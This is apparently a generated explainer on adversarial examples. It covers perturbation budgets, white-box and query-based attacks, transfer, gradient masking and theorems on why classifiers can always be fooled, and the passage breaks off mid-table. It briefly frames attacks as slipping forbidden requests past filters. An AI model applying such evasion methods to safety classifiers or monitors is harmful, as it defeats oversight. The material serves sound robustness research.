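# Why no classifier is fully robust to adversarial inputs, and how well combined classifiers withstand attackers who probe them

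## What does it mean to fool a classifier, and what can an attacker see?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels an email "spam" or "legitimate", and an image network uses a photograph's pixel values to label it "panda", "bus" or something else. Most classifiers learn this function from labelled examples, and developers judge them by their accuracy on examples kept out of training. That test measures how well a classifier handles inputs that turn up more or less by chance. Adversarial machine learning studies what happens when people choose inputs to get a wrong answer, as spammers do, or people trying to slip a forbidden request past a filter. Its best-known finding is that a small, well-chosen change to an input can usually make a classifier fail, even one with excellent test accuracy. Theorists have proved that under certain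 assumptions no classifier can avoid this.

Ordinary testing is a poor guide to robustness because attackers don't choose inputs at random. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect.

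The geometry is easiest to see with two numbers. Suppose a spam filter counts only the suspicious words in a message (s) and the ordinary office words (w), and blocks the message when 2s − w is greater than 4. Every message is then a point on a sheet of graph paper, and the line w = 2s − 4 divides the sheet into a "block" region and an "allow" region. That line is the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the classifier's answer changes. A message with five suspicious words and four ordinary ones scores 6, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds three ordinary words, the score falls to 3 and the message gets through. Misspelling two of the suspicious words, so that the filter no longer counts them, brings it down to 2. (Each suspicious word carries twice the weight of an ordinary one, so a spammer who wants to change as little as possible starts there.)

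Image classifiers work the same way in many more dimensions. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test collection, has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The boundary between "3" and "7" is a surface in that space. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The standard illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda and an altered copy that look identical to people. The network labels the original correctly but labels the copy as something else.

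*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject to work on spam in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a message past the linear filters of the day (filters that add up weighted word counts, like the one above) and leave it readable. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method using the gradient, the list of numbers that gives how fast a classifier's score changes as each input value changes. Biggio's group came from spam and malware detection and wanted to evade nonlinear classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its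 background, and were surprised to find that almost imperceptible ones were enough.

### How large a change?

An attacker who could change anything could replace the panda with a bus, but this wouldn't reveal a flaw in the classifier. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated distance measure. Two measures are common for images. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

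Suppose a grey image has three pixels with brightness values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A classifier adds the first and third values, subtracts twice the second, and answers "stripe" if the result is above 0.1 and "plain" otherwise. This image scores 0.20 − 2 × 0.50 + 0.80 = 0, so the classifier answers "plain". Here are two ways to alter the image.

| | Altered image | Change to each pixel | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Score |
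|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.23, 0.46, 0.80) | +0.03, −0.04, 0 | 0.04 | √0.0025 = 0.050 | 0.11 |
| B | (0.23, 0.47, 0.83) | +0.03, −0.03, +0.03 | 0.03 | √0.0027 ≈ 0.052 | 0.12 |

Both changes turn the answer into "stripe", but which one is smaller depends on the distance used. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows only B, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.050 allows only A. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless it specifies both the distance and ε.

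The usual budgets come from convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Digital images commonly store brightness in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to eight steps. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not interchangeable, because changing all 3,072 numbers in an image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) by 8/255 gives a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

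Change B moves every pixel by the same small amount, up where the classifier's weight is positive and down where it is negative, so all three steps push the score the same way and add up to 0.03 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.12. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that this effect grows with the size of the image. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n, which increases with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They tested this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s in MNIST with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits legible, the error rate was 99%. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to fail in the same way.

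Random noise is far less damaging than changes chosen to fool a classifier, because its effects on the output mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes chosen for that network reduced its accuracy to zero, though they averaged only about 0.06 per pixel, compared with 1 for the noise.

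Researchers know that the small-change rule is a simplification. A malware author doesn't care how much of a file changes as long as the program still does its damage. An attacker who can change the input further also has no reason to stop just across the classifier's decision boundary, and Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should let the attacker seek the most confident wrong answer possible within the allowed amount of change. Carlini and colleagues defend the rule on the narrower grounds that a classifier that fails a small-change test almost certainly wouldn't survive a realistic attacker, although passing the test doesn't show that it would.

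### When does an attack count as a success?

Three definitions of "gets it wrong" are in use, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes them. In what follows, x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, f is the classifier's answer and c is the true label.

- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier answers differently from before.
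- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier misclassifies the new input.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier no longer gives the original's true label.

The definitions give different results when an edit changes the input's true label. Suppose someone edits a handwritten 3 until anybody would read it as an 8. If a classifier that answered "3" before now answers "8", the edit succeeds under the first definition, because the prediction changed, and under the third, because the prediction no longer matches the original's label. It fails under the second, the error-region definition, because "8" is correct. If the classifier still answers "3", the edit succeeds only under the error-region definition.

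The three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original input correctly, so that f(x) = c(x), and the perturbation is too small to change the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x). All three then compare f(x′) with the same label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, observe that accurate classifiers and small perturbations nearly satisfy both conditions in practice, so experimenters can usually ignore the distinction.

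The choice of definition matters in theory. A perfect classifier gives the true label everywhere, so under the second definition, which is based on the error region, no attack on it can succeed. The other two definitions can still make it look fragile. For example, suppose a classifier looks at a row of switches and answers "yes" when the first three are all on, and that this rule is also the truth. Diochnos and colleagues derive a formula for such rules, which shows that an attacker needs on average 1.625 flips to change the answer. That is very low robustness for a classifier that never errs, but every one of those flips changes the right answer too. They recommend the error-region definition for this reason, and a reader of any proof that adversarial examples are unavoidable has to check which definition it uses.

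All three definitions also concern only whether a suitable x′ exists within the budget. Even when one does, finding it may take more computation than any attacker has.

Over a whole test set, the natural measure of robustness is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard for the usual budgets, even with single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so no known algorithm stays practical as the problem grows. Researchers instead run attacks and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. This figure can be too high but not too low, because a better attack might succeed where the ones tried failed. A measured 60% therefore means that the true share is 60% or less. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to reduce this overestimate.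 AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the images still classified correctly after the earlier ones. The leaderboard also lists any lower figure that another attack achieves. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models give up, still relies on that leaderboard and its budgets.

### What can the attacker see?

The difficulty of an attack depends a good deal on what the attacker can see of the classifier. A white-box attacker knows its parameters and can compute its gradients. For the three-pixel classifier, this attacker can work out change B on paper from the weights (1, −2, 1), without testing any inputs.

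A score-based attacker can't see the classifier's internals but receives a number with each answer. Raising the middle pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.02, which reveals that pixel's weight. The attacker can find all three weights with four queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. With a real network, the same method only estimates the gradient near one input and requires many more queries.

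A decision-based attacker sees only the final answer to each query, such as blocked or allowed. If the attacker makes small changes to the three-pixel image, the classifier keeps returning "plain" until one of them crosses the boundary, and until then the attacker can't tell whether the changes are helping. Even so, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists a family of methods that succeed using labels alone.

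Real attackers often fall somewhere in between. They may know a network's design but not its parameters. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, knows that its makers trained it on malware and has some idea of which features of a file it examines.

Evaluations nevertheless tend to assume the white-box case. They follow a principle that security engineers have used since the nineteenth century, which is to design a system as if the enemy knows how it works. A classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse isn't always true. Carlini and colleagues still allow the defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and can't be extracted through queries, much like an encryption key.

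An attacker may know the classifier without knowing its defences. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish the static attacker, who uses existing methods and is unaware of any defence, from the adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in place and designs the attack for it. Biggio and Roli recount an example of why this difference matters. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it as aggressively as they could. They succeeded with 0.025% of the files and supposed that the detector's nonlinearity protected it. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and when they later tried a gradient method made for nonlinear ones, detectors of this kind proved vulnerable.

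An attacker with no access to a classifier can also develop attacks on a different one, because adversarial examples made for one classifier tend to fool others. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six MNIST models and tested them on the other five. Depending on the pair, between 2% and 87% of the digits fooled the second model, and the lowest rates were little better than those for random noise. More surprisingly, transfer also occurred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, which meant that the weaknesses were not just accidents of one training run.

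Gradient masking makes a weak defence look strong. The defence hides useful gradients, so weak attacks fail even though the adversarial examples still exist. Suppose the owner of the three-pixel classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest hundredth before computing the score. A tiny nudge now usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. But image B's pixels are already in whole hundredths, so rounding doesn't change them and the classifier still labels the image "stripe". An attacker who knows about the rounding can also leave it out when computing the gradient.

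Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference, all presented as resistant to white-box attackers. Seven relied on some form of masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part, staying within the budget each defence's designers had set. They also listed signs of masking. One is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, which shouldn't happen, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Another is that an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.

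## Why do some proofs say that any classifier can be fooled?

In 2018, after researchers had broken one published defence after another, several groups considered whether the defences were failing because a good defence might be impossible, and they proved that it is for certain kinds of data. Whatever classifier is used on such data, most inputs lie close to a point where its answer is wrong, or at least different. The proofs treat a classifier only as a way of dividing up the space of inputs, so they don't depend on how it works. They all rest on concentration of measure, a geometric property of many high-dimensional distributions.

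### Why do points crowd around every boundary?

If n numbers are drawn independently from the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Points drawn this way follow the standard Gaussian distribution. The square of each number is 1 on average, so the squares add up to about n and the point lies about √n from the origin. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and for that n the distance is about 55. Nearly every point lies between 53 and 58 from the origin.

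The point's position along any one fixed direction is a single number from the same bell curve, with standard deviation 1, however many dimensions there are. If a flat boundary through the origin cuts the space in half, 99% of points lie within 2.58 of it, even though they are about 55 from the origin and typically 78 from one another. Those larger distances combine small contributions from thousands of dimensions, while the distance to the boundary depends on only one direction.

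The half of the space on one side of that boundary has probability 50%. If we widen it to include every point within a distance of 2.33, its probability rises to 99%. Any other set with probability 50%, whatever its shape, rises to at least 99% when widened by the same distance. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, gains the least from widening among all sets with a given probability. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces the inequality to work by Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974. It is a case of concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional distributions for almost every point to lie close to any set of substantial probability.

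The inputs a classifier gets wrong can be such a set. Let Φ(t) be the chance that a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) number falls below t, so Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(2.33) ≈ 99%. Let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(1%) ≈ −2.33. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the classifier errs on a set E that has probability p.

1. Choose a half-space with the same probability as E, namely all points whose first coordinate is below a, where a = Φ⁻¹(p).
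2. Widen it by ε. It now contains all points whose first coordinate is below a + ε, so its probability is Φ(a + ε).
3. By the isoperimetric inequality, widening E by ε gives at least as much probability as widening the half-space.

The points within ε of an error therefore have probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε).

With an error rate of p = 1%, at least Φ(0), or half, of all points lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least Φ(2.33), or 99%, lie within 4.65. A typical point lies about 55 from the origin, so these distances are roughly 4% and 8% of its length. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

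| Error rate p | Half of all points lie within | 99% of points lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| one in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| one in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |

Cutting the classifier's error rate by a factor of ten million, from 1% to one in a billion, lengthens the first distance by a factor of only 2.6. A classifier reaches these distances when all its errors lie beyond one flat boundary, and no other arrangement of the same number of errors gives more robustness.

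The distances in the table are the same for any number of dimensions, but a typical point's length grows with the number of dimensions, so the same distance becomes a smaller fraction of it. A change of 2.33 is about two thirds of that length in 12 dimensions, 4% in 3,072 and 0.2% in a million.

### What do a few errors imply?

Real inputs aren't standard Gaussian, and the published theorems differ mainly in which distributions they cover. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a distribution simple enough to analyse directly. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The researchers trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million test points. They then used gradients to search for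 errors, moving only along the sphere so that the true label couldn't change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem limits how far away the errors can be. If a classifier errs on a share p of the inner sphere, with p at most one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

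Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√n.

The proof resembles the Gaussian one but uses a cap (the piece of a sphere cut off by a plane) instead of a half-space. Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 has a standard deviation of about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.045 when n is 500. A cap with 1% of the surface therefore extends down to about 0.10 above the equator, and most of the other points are also close to the equator.

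Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure, the average distance from a point to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the theorem allows for that error rate. These networks could hardly have become more robust without becoming more accurate. The same geometry implies that most errors are close to a correctly classified point. So on this data, adversarial examples have no special feature for a detector to look for, because ordinary errors are also close to correctly classified points.

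One of the three designs, a quadratic network, had no adversarial examples once it was completely accurate. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid that the researchers could calculate from its parameters, and after 50 million training points the ellipsoid lay entirely between the two spheres. When they trained the network on only one million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but its ellipsoid fell outside the gap between the spheres along most of its 500 axes, and adversarial examples existed.

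*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to any space with enough concentration. It describes a space by its concentration function α(b), which is the largest probability that a random point lies more than b away from a set, over all sets with probability at least one half. For the standard Gaussian, α(2.33) is 1%.

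If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. To see why, suppose that at least half of all inputs, which we'll call the safe set, are more than b away from every error. Because the safe set has probability at least one half, all but α(b) of the probability lies within b of it. The errors have more probability than α(b), so at least one error must lie within b of a safe input. This contradicts the definition of the safe set, so the safe set can't contain half of all inputs.

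One more step extends the result from half of the inputs to nearly all of them. The inputs within b of an error now have more than half the probability, so expanding that set by a further distance b₂ leaves at most α(b₂) of the probability outside it. In the Gaussian example with 1% errors, b and b₂ are each about 2.33, so the total distance is again about 4.65.

The theorem is useful once α is known for a space, and mathematicians have worked it out for many. In a "normal Lévy family", a sequence of spaces with one for each dimension n, α(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²n) for some fixed numbers k₁ and k₂. If the error rate stays constant, the change needed to reach an error from almost any input shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. (This assumes distances are scaled so that the space stays about the same size as n grows.) Spheres, Gaussians and cubes all belong to such families, and so does the set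 of all orderings of n objects.

Such proofs also cover lists of n independent features, whatever the distribution of each feature, if distance is the number of features that the attacker changes. For these lists, Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality due to Talagrand. If a set of inputs has probability p, the inputs more than b changes away from it have total probability at most exp(−b²/n)/p. Suppose there are 10,000 features and the classifier errs on 1% of inputs. Setting this bound to 1% gives b ≈ 304, so for 99% of inputs, changing about 3% of the features is enough to cause an error. With a million features, changing about 0.3% is enough. The argument requires the features to be independent, and the words of a message, for example, are not.

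Dohmatob (2018), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar result by a different route, based on the cost of moving probability around. Think of the inputs of one class as a heap of sand spread over the space. Reshaping this heap, μ, into another heap, ν, means moving the sand. Write W₂ for the root-mean-square distance that it travels under the best plan. Write KL for the relative entropy of ν from μ, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Dohmatob assumes that the class satisfies Talagrand's transport inequality,

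W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(ν‖μ)),

where σ is a fixed number that works as the natural noise level of the class. In other words, it never takes much travel to produce a heap that differs little from the original.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let p be the share of the class that the classifier gets wrong, and let q be the share that lies more than ε from any point the classifier gets wrong. Build an "error heap" by keeping only the misclassified inputs and scaling them up to a full heap. Its relative entropy from the original is log(1/p), using natural logarithms. Build a "safe heap" in the same way from the inputs more than ε away, with relative entropy log(1/q). Sand could travel from the error heap to the safe heap by way of the original, and the transport inequality limits the cost of each leg. But every grain has to travel at least ε, because the two heaps are at least that far apart.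 Hence

ε ≤ σ√(2 log(1/p)) + σ√(2 log(1/q)).

Once ε exceeds the first term, this inequality forces q to be small. With σ = 1 and p = 1%, the first term is 3.03, and at ε = 6.07 at most 1% of the class can still be safe. The exact Gaussian calculation gave 4.65 for the same case, so the more general method gives a somewhat weaker bound, but it applies to many more distributions. Its assumption holds for stretched and tilted Gaussians, uniform distributions on spheres, and any distribution made by applying to a Gaussian a function that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Dohmatob can therefore recover the concentric-spheres result as a special case, apart from constants.

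All three theorems in this group require some initial error. If that error, p, is zero, log(1/p) is infinite and Dohmatob's bound sets no limit. The concentration argument of Mahloujifar and colleagues also fails, because there is no set of errors to expand. The quadratic network of Gilmer and colleagues shows that a classifier can avoid these limits by having no initial error.

### Can a classifier with no errors be fooled?

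The Gaussian derivation also works if E is the set of all points that the classifier labels "bus", rather than a set of errors. If this set has probability 1%, then 99% of all points lie within 4.65 of an input labelled "bus", and an attacker who wants that answer needs only a small change. A theorem about changed answers instead of errors can therefore cover perfect classifiers as well. Mahloujifar and colleagues show in an appendix that, in a normal Lévy family, a change of order 1/√n can alter the answer for 99% of inputs if no label covers more than 99% of the probability.

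In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) apply this approach to images. They assume that a generator, such as a neural network that makes synthetic pictures, turns d independent numbers drawn from a bell curve into an image. They also assume that the generator is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving the d numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L × t, for some fixed L.

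Each class of images then corresponds to a region of the Gaussian space that the numbers come from. If no class has more than half the probability, the classes other than "bus" together have at least half, and the isoperimetric inequality puts most of the "bus" region close to them. The same holds for every other class. Adding up the results, Fawzi and colleagues find that the share of images whose answer changes somewhere within distance η is at least

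1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled to the same average length as the Gaussian points, that length is at least √(d − 1). For example, if L = 1 and d = 10,000, the images have an average length of about 100, and a change of size 2 would alter the classifier's answer for at least 83% of them.

A classifier with more classes is easier to fool. By the more exact formula, moving the d numbers by a distance of 1 can change the answer for at least 68% of images when there are two equally common classes, 89% when there are ten, and 98% when there are 1,000.

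The shape of the classes matters too. The formula is exact when two classes meet at a flat boundary in the Gaussian space, and Fawzi and colleagues contrast this with classes that alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. If d = 100 and the attacker can move the numbers by 0.05, only 4% of points are close enough to a flat boundary between two equal classes for the classifier's answer to change, compared with more than 99% for a checkerboard of unit squares.

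The same paper offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and no class is too large, then the share of images guaranteed to have a single change that fools both is only 2δ lower than the share guaranteed for one classifier. With η = 3L and 2% disagreement, the guaranteed share is still about 94%.

The attacks in these results always turn one generated image into another. An attacker who can also use images that the generator can't produce may succeed with a smaller change. The classifier's designer can limit this advantage by having the classifier replace each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, and then label that image. Fawzi and colleagues show that an unrestricted attacker then needs a change at least half as large as an attacker confined to generated images would need. The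 proof uses the triangle inequality. Because the original is itself a generated image, the replacement is no further from the altered input than the original is, so the original and the replacement are at most twice as far apart as the size of the attacker's change.

A perfect classifier changes its answer only where the true label changes, so for such a classifier the theorem implies that the classes themselves lie close together. Fawzi and colleagues apply this to human vision. If people's judgements set the true labels, either small changes to an image can fool people too, or natural images don't come from a smooth generator with many dimensions.

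Shafahi and colleagues drop the generator and work with images directly. With every pixel value between 0 and 1, an image of n values is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. Their theorem has two conditions:

- The density of the class never exceeds a finite number U. An even spread over the whole cube has density 1 everywhere, so U measures how tightly the class bunches up.
- The classifier assigns the class at most half of the cube's volume.

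Draw a random image from the class. Then the classifier either gets it wrong already or gives a different answer somewhere within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give this form after correcting a misprint in the original exponent. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%. In 3,072 dimensions, the cube's diagonal is about 55 long, so a change of 1 is small by comparison.

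The proof carries the Gaussian result over to the cube. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian point gives a number between 0 and 1, and the resulting points fill the cube evenly. This map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. The part of the cube that doesn't get the class's label has at least half the volume, so the matching Gaussian region has probability at least one half. Widening that part by ε in the cube corresponds to widening the Gaussian region by at least 2.5ε, which leaves a probability of at most 1 − Φ(2.5ε) outside it. All the safe images lie in this remainder, whose volume in the cube is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Because the density of the class is at most U, the probability that an image from the class is safe is at most U times that volume.

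When U = 1, the class is spread evenly over the entire cube, so a classifier that assigns at most half the cube to that class gets at least half of the class's images wrong before anyone attacks. A perfect classifier has to fit the whole class into that half, which requires U to be at least 2. At U = 2 and ε = 1, the bound is 98.6%, so the theorem does cover perfect classifiers, but it guarantees only a change of label.

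But the bound depends heavily on U. If the class uses only the darker half of each pixel's range and is spread evenly there, it fills 1/2ⁿ of the cube. U is then 2 to the power 3,072, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε is about 26, nearly half the cube's diagonal. How concentrated real image classes are is an empirical question.

Shafahi and colleagues also consider a classifier that can answer "don't know". If it assigned real labels to only a tiny part of the cube, an attacker might have trouble turning one label into another. But the attacker could still easily push images into the "don't know" region, which might be enough for someone who only wants to disrupt the system.

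### Does the choice of distance matter?

The results above for Gaussians, spheres and cubes use ℓ2 distance. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues also prove a result for attackers who can change only a few values, but by any amount. Under the same conditions on the class, the probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example that differs from it in at most k values is at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). For U = 2 and n = 3,072, this bound reaches 99% when k is 136, about 4% of the values.

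Guarantees are harder to prove for an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each value separately. Shafahi and colleagues get the same formula as for ℓ2, but ℓ∞ budgets are much smaller numbers. At the common budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative probability, which guarantees nothing. They show that some sets in the cube do grow about this slowly when widened in ℓ∞ distance, so the problem is not just a weakness of their proof.

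Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian and that a classifier errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. An attacker who can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 4.65 can raise that coordinate by the full 4.65. An attacker limited to an ℓ∞ distance of 0.11 can raise it by only 0.11, and changing the other 3,071 coordinates by the same amount does not help.

Dohmatob nevertheless states a corollary in which the ℓ∞ change needed shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It implies that at most 1% of inputs in this example are safe at a budget of 0.11, but nearly 99% are. The last step of the proof is wrong because it uses an inequality between the two distances in the wrong direction. The ℓ2 theorem doesn't depend on that step. Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation for linear classifiers, in which tiny changes to many pixels add up, isn't in doubt either, but it applies only to classifiers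 that give weight to many pixels, not to every classifier.

### Does a nearby error help the attacker?

Each of these five theorems compares the sizes of sets. The proofs show that points far from any error have little probability, so most inputs have an error nearby. They don't show how to change a given input to reach that error.

In the Gaussian example, the attacker has to move the point 2.33 in one particular direction in a 3,072-dimensional space. A step of that length in a random direction typically moves the point only about 0.04 in the required direction. To move it the full 2.33, a random step would typically have to be about 129 long, more than twice the distance from the origin to a typical point.

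Gilmer and colleagues could find the network's errors because they had its gradients, and they took up to 1,000 gradient steps from each starting point. They still couldn't be sure of finding the nearest error, since that problem is NP-hard in general. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the search may be even harder when the classifier's output is flat around an input or the attacker can't see inside the classifier. Adversarial examples could then exist near almost every image and still be of little use to an attacker.

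For some distributions, though, theorists have proved that the search is feasible. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks for product distributions, in which the features are independent. The attacks find the nearby point in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. They work for any error rate that is not negligible, so the difficulty of the search can protect a classifier for such data only if its errors are extremely rare.

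## Do those proofs apply to real data?

The theorems cover inputs spread fairly evenly over a high-dimensional space, but photographs aren't spread that way. A point picked at random from the 3,072-dimensional cube that holds the CIFAR-10 images almost always looks like coloured static. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny part of the space, and that one does exist if all the classes are concentrated in this way and lie far enough apart.

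### When can a robust classifier exist?

Pal and colleagues scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if an attacker who can move inputs by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε can get a wrong answer for at most a share δ of them. A class is localised if at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in some set whose volume is at most

C·exp(−nε),

where C is a constant. (Pal and colleagues say "concentrated" instead of "localised", but this is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, which makes attacks easier.)

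To see why robustness requires localisation, let A be the region that a robust classifier labels "bus". A picture of a bus is safe only if every point within ε of it is also in A. The safe pictures therefore lie in S, the set that remains after removing an outer layer of thickness ε from A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a result about the volumes of sets, S has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume of A, which is less than exp(−nε). With ε = 0.01 and n = 3,072, this is less than one part in ten trillion. The fraction is so small because nearly all of a shape's volume in high dimensions is in its outer layer. If the classifier is robust on buses, nearly all pictures of buses must lie in S.

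This condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Pal and colleagues assume that no permitted change takes an input outside the ball, so all the data lie in a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε, which has (1 − ε)ⁿ of the original ball's volume. The theorem adds that the class must also be tiny compared with the region that gets its label, but that region can be large. If 95% of pictures show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust, and the theorem implies little about how the dog pictures are distributed.

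Localisation isn't enough, since two classes might share the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. Each class k must have a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier then exists that fails on at most δ + γ of inputs. It gives label k to every point within ε of S_k. If the sets are more than 2ε apart, these enlarged sets don't overlap, and an attacker can't move an input from S_k out of the region with its label. If they overlap, the classifier has to cut out the overlaps, which adds at most γ to the share of inputs it fails on.

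One of their examples uses a sphere in many dimensions. The points in class 1 are spread evenly by distance from a point P, from 0 to 0.1, and class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut separates the two classes, and an attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 can push only a tenth of class 1 across it. The attacker can push almost none of class 2 across, because nearly all of it lies close to the equator if P is the pole. The theorem that Shafahi and colleagues proved for spheres doesn't rule out such a robust classifier because, like their cube theorem, it depends on the highest density of the class, and the density of class 1 has no upper limit near P.

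The positive theorem shows only that a robust classifier exists. To build one, a designer would need to know the sets S_k, and nobody has a description of, for example, the set of all bus photographs. Pal and colleagues construct a classifier with proven guarantees for the special case where each class lies close to its own low-dimensional plane, and they test it on MNIST.

### Are real image classes localised?

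Researchers have tried to measure how closely real datasets resemble the ones in the theorems. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, describes several methods that estimate a dataset's concentration and use it to work out how robust any classifier could be. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that these studies used only small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and wanted to know what happens when the same pictures get larger.

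They used three collections: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures, which a classifier has to attribute to one of ten image generators. They shrank every picture to several sizes, so the number of dimensions varied while the content stayed the same.

To estimate a class's volume, they drew a box around all its images in the n-dimensional space, with the sides lined up with the main directions in which the images vary. They then calculated

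λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

The whole cube has volume 1, so its λ is 0. A λ of 0.80 means that the sides of the box are on average (the geometric mean) e^−0.80, or 0.45, as long as the sides of the cube. If λ stayed constant as the pictures grew, the volume would shrink exponentially with the number of dimensions. In fact λ rose, so the volume shrank even faster:

| Average λ of a class | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
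|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Generated pictures | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

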